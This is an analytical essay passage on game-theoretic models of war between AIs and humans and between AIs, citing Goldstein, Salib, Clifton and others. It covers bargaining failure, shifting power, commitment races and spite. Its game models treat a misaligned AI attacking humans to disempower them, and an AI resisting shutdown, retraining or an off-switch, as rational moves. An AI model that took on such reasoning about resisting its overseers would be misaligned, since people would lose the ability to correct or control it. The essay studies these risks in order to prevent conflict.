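The most developed analysis of war involving AI is about a war between AIs and humans. *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025), considers AIs that have roughly human-level power, reason strategically and have goals that conflict with ours. Goldstein uses the bargaining model of war, associated with the political scientist James Fearon. The model is meant to explain why wars happen even though they destroy things, which should lead both sides to prefer dividing the resources peacefully.

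Suppose humanity and an AI each have a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the resources. Each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% from fighting, so both gain from any deal that gives each more than 40%. If the AI's chance of winning is only 30%, the AI expects 24% from fighting and humanity expects 56%, which again leaves a fifth of the resources to bargain over. In general, if war would destroy a share d of the resources, the side with probability p of winning expects p(1 − d) and the other expects (1 − p)(1 − d). These add up to 1 − d, so a share d is always left to bargain over.

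The room for a deal can disappear if the two sides disagree about who would win. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake and each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each wants at least 56% of the total, and together they want 112%. With that much destruction, no deal is possible once their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125%.

Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree unusually widely about who would win a war between them. Nobody knows how to convert a benchmark score into a chance of winning a war. Neither side would have earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and some familiar weapons, such as biological ones, might not harm software. AIs and humans might also analyse the same evidence differently. Many people may assume that AIs will always be docile, which in effect puts humanity's chance of victory at 100%. They would then leave the AI no more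 than 20% of the resources in the example, and the AI would prefer war if it put its own chance of victory above 25%. Both sides would also have reason to bluff about their strength.

Even if the two sides agree about their present chances of winning, those chances may change. Suppose they bargain now and again in ten years, over resources worth 1 each time. A war would destroy a fifth of the resources at stake, and a war now would settle both rounds. Humanity has a 90% chance of winning today but would have only a 10% chance in ten years. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to humanity. If humanity keeps the peace, it can get at most 1 now. In ten years the AI could expect 0.72 from fighting and would accept nothing less, leaving humanity with at most 0.28. Peace is worth at most 1.28 to humanity, which is less than 1.44, so humanity should attack now.

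The AI would promise not to use its future strength, but nobody could hold it to the promise. If humanity's chance were going to fall only to 60%, the AI could prevent the war by giving up at least 96% of the resources now. Goldstein cites Fearon's argument that rational agents may be able to bargain their way through gradual shifts in power, but he worries that AI's power will shift abruptly, because new abilities can appear suddenly and AIs may help improve AIs. Some bargains would themselves shift power. For example, an AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation.

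### Does this argument need either kind of realism?

Goldstein places his analysis in the realist tradition because he explains war by relative power and incentives rather than leaders' personalities, but his argument doesn't require offensive realism. Two agents that misjudge each other's strength can go to war whether they want safety, land or paperclips. The problem of shifting power requires anarchy, which both kinds of realist accept, but it doesn't require agents to put survival first or seek dominance. AIs could therefore go to war even if defensive realism described them better.

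Motives still affect how serious the problem is. If humanity knew that the AI would never want more than 5% of the resources, however powerful it became, peace would be worth 1.9 to humanity in the example above, compared with 1.44 for war. A satiable goal could therefore prevent a war that a shift in power would otherwise cause, but humanity would need to verify the goal, because the AI's own word would not be enough.

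The bargaining model also suggests different remedies from Jervis's models. If an agent is overconfident, a demonstration of strength may correct its estimate, much as in the deterrence model. But if power is about to shift, neither friendly gestures nor threats will remove the reason to fight now, even if both sides understand each other perfectly. Goldstein recommends better measurement of AI capabilities for the first problem and limits on how fast those capabilities grow for the second.

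Goldstein also asks how a war would stay limited once it had begun. He models the choice as a Stag Hunt in which both sides prefer a limited war to a total one. With his payoffs, each side should show restraint only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. States often coordinate by respecting obvious lines such as a coast, a border or the ban on nuclear weapons. AIs may have no civilians or cities that humans could spare in return for AIs sparing ours, and their data centres may be inside human cities. One of his suggestions is to give AIs their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that a war could stop at its border.

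In a war between two AIs, both sides would have similar things to lose, so they might more easily recognise a limit such as sparing each other's backups. They might also analyse evidence in similar ways, which would reduce disagreement about who would win. But the problem of shifting power would be at least as severe, because either AI could suddenly pull ahead.

### A game in which attacking always pays

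*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) presents a more pessimistic model, in which humans and a misaligned AI each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. An attack is an attempt to disempower the other side permanently. For humans, this includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
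| The AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

As in Chupilkin's game, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. Salib and Goldstein think the law makes this prisoner's dilemma likely, because an AI's owner may replace it at any time and the state will back the owner.

Threatening an AI with legal punishment wouldn't help if it already expects humans to shut it down or retrain it when they can, because it has nothing more to lose by attacking. Deterrence fails in this case, and more toughness could not prevent that. A threat can work only if the AI expects to be better off behaving than attacking.

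*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, defines measures of two motives for attacking in such games. "Greed" is what an agent gains by attacking a peaceful opponent instead of keeping the peace. "Fear" is what it loses by holding back instead of fighting when the opponent attacks. In Salib and Goldstein's game, greed is 5,000 − 3,000 = 2,000 and fear is 1,000 − 0 = 1,000. Since greed is positive, the AI would attack even if it were certain that humans would leave it alone for now.

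That doesn't make it a greedy agent in the sense used for the three types. The AI might attack peaceful humans to get their resources, or because they might shut it down next year. Salib and Goldstein mention both reasons, and the payoffs combine them. A security-driven expansionist could therefore have the same payoffs as a greedy agent, although only the expansionist would stop attacking if someone guaranteed its safety.

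The game is also very simple, since it treats humanity as one player, allows no small attacks and gives each side a single move. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the real situation might be a Stag Hunt or a game of Chicken, in which each side most wants to avoid a collision but hopes the other will give way. A small change in the payoffs is enough to change the game. If a surprise attack did so much damage that it brought the attacker only 2,500, greed would fall to −500 while fear stayed at 1,000. Each side should then hold back if it was more than two-thirds sure that the other would.

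Their own proposals show how sensitive the results are to the assumed payoffs. Suppose the law gave AIs a right not to be deleted but let humans keep exploiting their work. In one version of the game, an AI that obeys then gets 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get from fighting, and humans get 3,500. But if a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement can work. Humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to keep the AI obedient, leaving them with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring it. The peace in the first version also depends, oddly, on humans continuing to exploit the AI. If they left it alone instead, the AI would do better by attacking.

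Salib and Goldstein prefer to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. Trade benefits both sides, so it could make a long peace worth more than conquest. With invented numbers, suppose trade raises the value of peace from 3,000 to 6,000 for each side and leaves the other outcomes unchanged. Greed falls to −1,000, but fear is still 1,000, so an agent that expects an attack should still attack. Each side now holds back if it thinks the other is more likely to hold back than to attack. Trade has removed the incentive to attack a side that holds back, but fear could still start a spiral, so the two sides would still need ways to reassure each other.

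### How might bargaining between AIs go wrong?

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) ask in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* why very capable AIs would fight wars that leave all of them worse off. These AIs might have solutions that states lack, such as a joint successor or inspection by copies.

AIs could even replace a war with a simulation of one. Suppose two AIs both want a prize worth 100 that they cannot divide. They trust a simulator that puts A's chance of winning a war at 60%, and each side would lose 20 by fighting. War is then worth 40 to A and 20 to B on average, while a lottery with the same odds would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B. But the loser would have to honour the result, so the AIs would still need a way to make binding promises.

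Clifton and colleagues doubt that AIs would always have these abilities in time. Early systems might be able to start a destructive war before they could redesign themselves to be more transparent. Or an AI might put off the redesign because a rival would get ahead while it was under way. A small improvement in the ability to make commitments could also make matters worse by encouraging more threats.

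Commitments are especially dangerous in a game of Chicken. Suppose each AI can commit itself to start a war unless it gets its way. In Clifton's example, both get 0 if neither commits. If only one commits, it gets 1 and the other gets −1, but if both commit, the result is a disaster and they get −10 each. In the equilibrium where they choose at random, each commits 10% of the time, so the chance of a disaster is 1%. Over 69 separate disputes, at least one disaster would be more likely than not.

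Jervis's models don't quite cover this danger, because it can arise even when neither AI is afraid and both are as firm as the deterrence model requires. Transparency can help, since if A can watch B closely, it may catch B preparing a commitment and stop it. But transparency can also do harm, since B has more reason to commit itself if A can see it do so. One remedy is to make commitments less rigid, for example by adding a rule that conflicting demands lead to another round of bargaining before either AI carries out a threat.

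The Center on Long-Term Risk also worries about spiteful agents, which the three labels don't cover. Its *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) defines spite as a preference for frustrating others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. Training could produce spite by accident. If developers select the agents that score best relative to their opponents, an agent can succeed by harming the others, even if doing so leaves it somewhat worse off.

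Spite leaves less room for a deal. In the earlier example, where each side expects 40% from war, A will insist on about 47% instead of 40% if it counts each unit B gets as half a unit lost. If both sides counted the other's gains fully as their own losses, only an exactly equal division would prevent war. An agent that judged its safety by relative power might bargain in much the same way, because any gain for B would make it feel less safe. AIs that thought like Mearsheimer's great powers would therefore find it harder to reach a deal, though bargaining can also fail without offensive realism.

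Training spite out of AIs could also leave them unable to deter attacks, if it meant they would never harm anyone in response. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore wants to find policies on punishment that preserve AIs' ability to deter without encouraging vengefulness.

### Which premises about AI change the answer?

Five premises about advanced AI agents matter most. The table gives the likely effect of each if it is true and all else is equal.

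| Premise | Spirals | Failures of deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents have satiable goals | Little change, because they may still fear losing what they have | Less likely, because conquest would gain them little |
| Agents can read one another's intentions | Less likely, unless they find real plans to dominate | Less likely, because others can identify a greedy agent early |
| Attack has the advantage | More likely | More likely |
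| Agents care about their own survival | More likely | Less likely, because threats to destroy them carry weight |
| One agent could gain permanent dominance | More likely, because misplaced trust could be fatal | More likely, because the prize is greater |

Two of the premises mainly affect whether spirals or failures of deterrence are the greater danger. If AIs have satiable goals and care a great deal about survival, they have little to gain from aggression and much to fear, so spirals are the greater danger. If their goals are insatiable and they treat their copies as expendable, they are harder to frighten but also harder to deter. To deter them, others would have to threaten their goals or make their attacks fail.

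An advantage to attack and a chance of permanent dominance make both dangers worse. Jervis held that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm and exploiting others brings little gain. If a successful attack could secure permanent dominance, both the harm and the gain would be enormous. Van Evera argues in *Military Power and the Causes of War* that when striking first is an advantage, some states attack because they expect to win and others because they expect to be attacked.

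Agents with different motives can also make one another more dangerous. Suppose agent A faces a frightened agent, B, and a greedy one, C. A needs weapons to deter C, but B can't be sure whom A would use them against. If A disarms to reassure B, it tempts C to attack. A deal with B alone would help only if A could prove it would never use the weapons against B.

In a larger group, a few greedy agents might be enough to start a general war. Suppose one AI in five is greedy, the rest want only security, and nobody can tell them apart. Suppose too that striking first is as advantageous as in the earlier example, where an agent should do so if it sees more than a 12.5% chance of being attacked. The greedy agents attack because they expect to win, so any security seeker faces at least a 20% chance that a given opponent will attack, and should strike first. The other security seekers will reason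 the same way, which raises the risk well above 20%, and everyone attacks.

Stronger defences could prevent this. With the better defences in that example, the threshold rose to 50%, so a 20% risk would no longer reach it. The greedy agents would also succeed less often and might not attack at all. Readable intentions could also help, by letting the four in five that aren't greedy trust one another and unite against the fifth. But each might leave the fighting to the others, as in the volunteer's dilemma.
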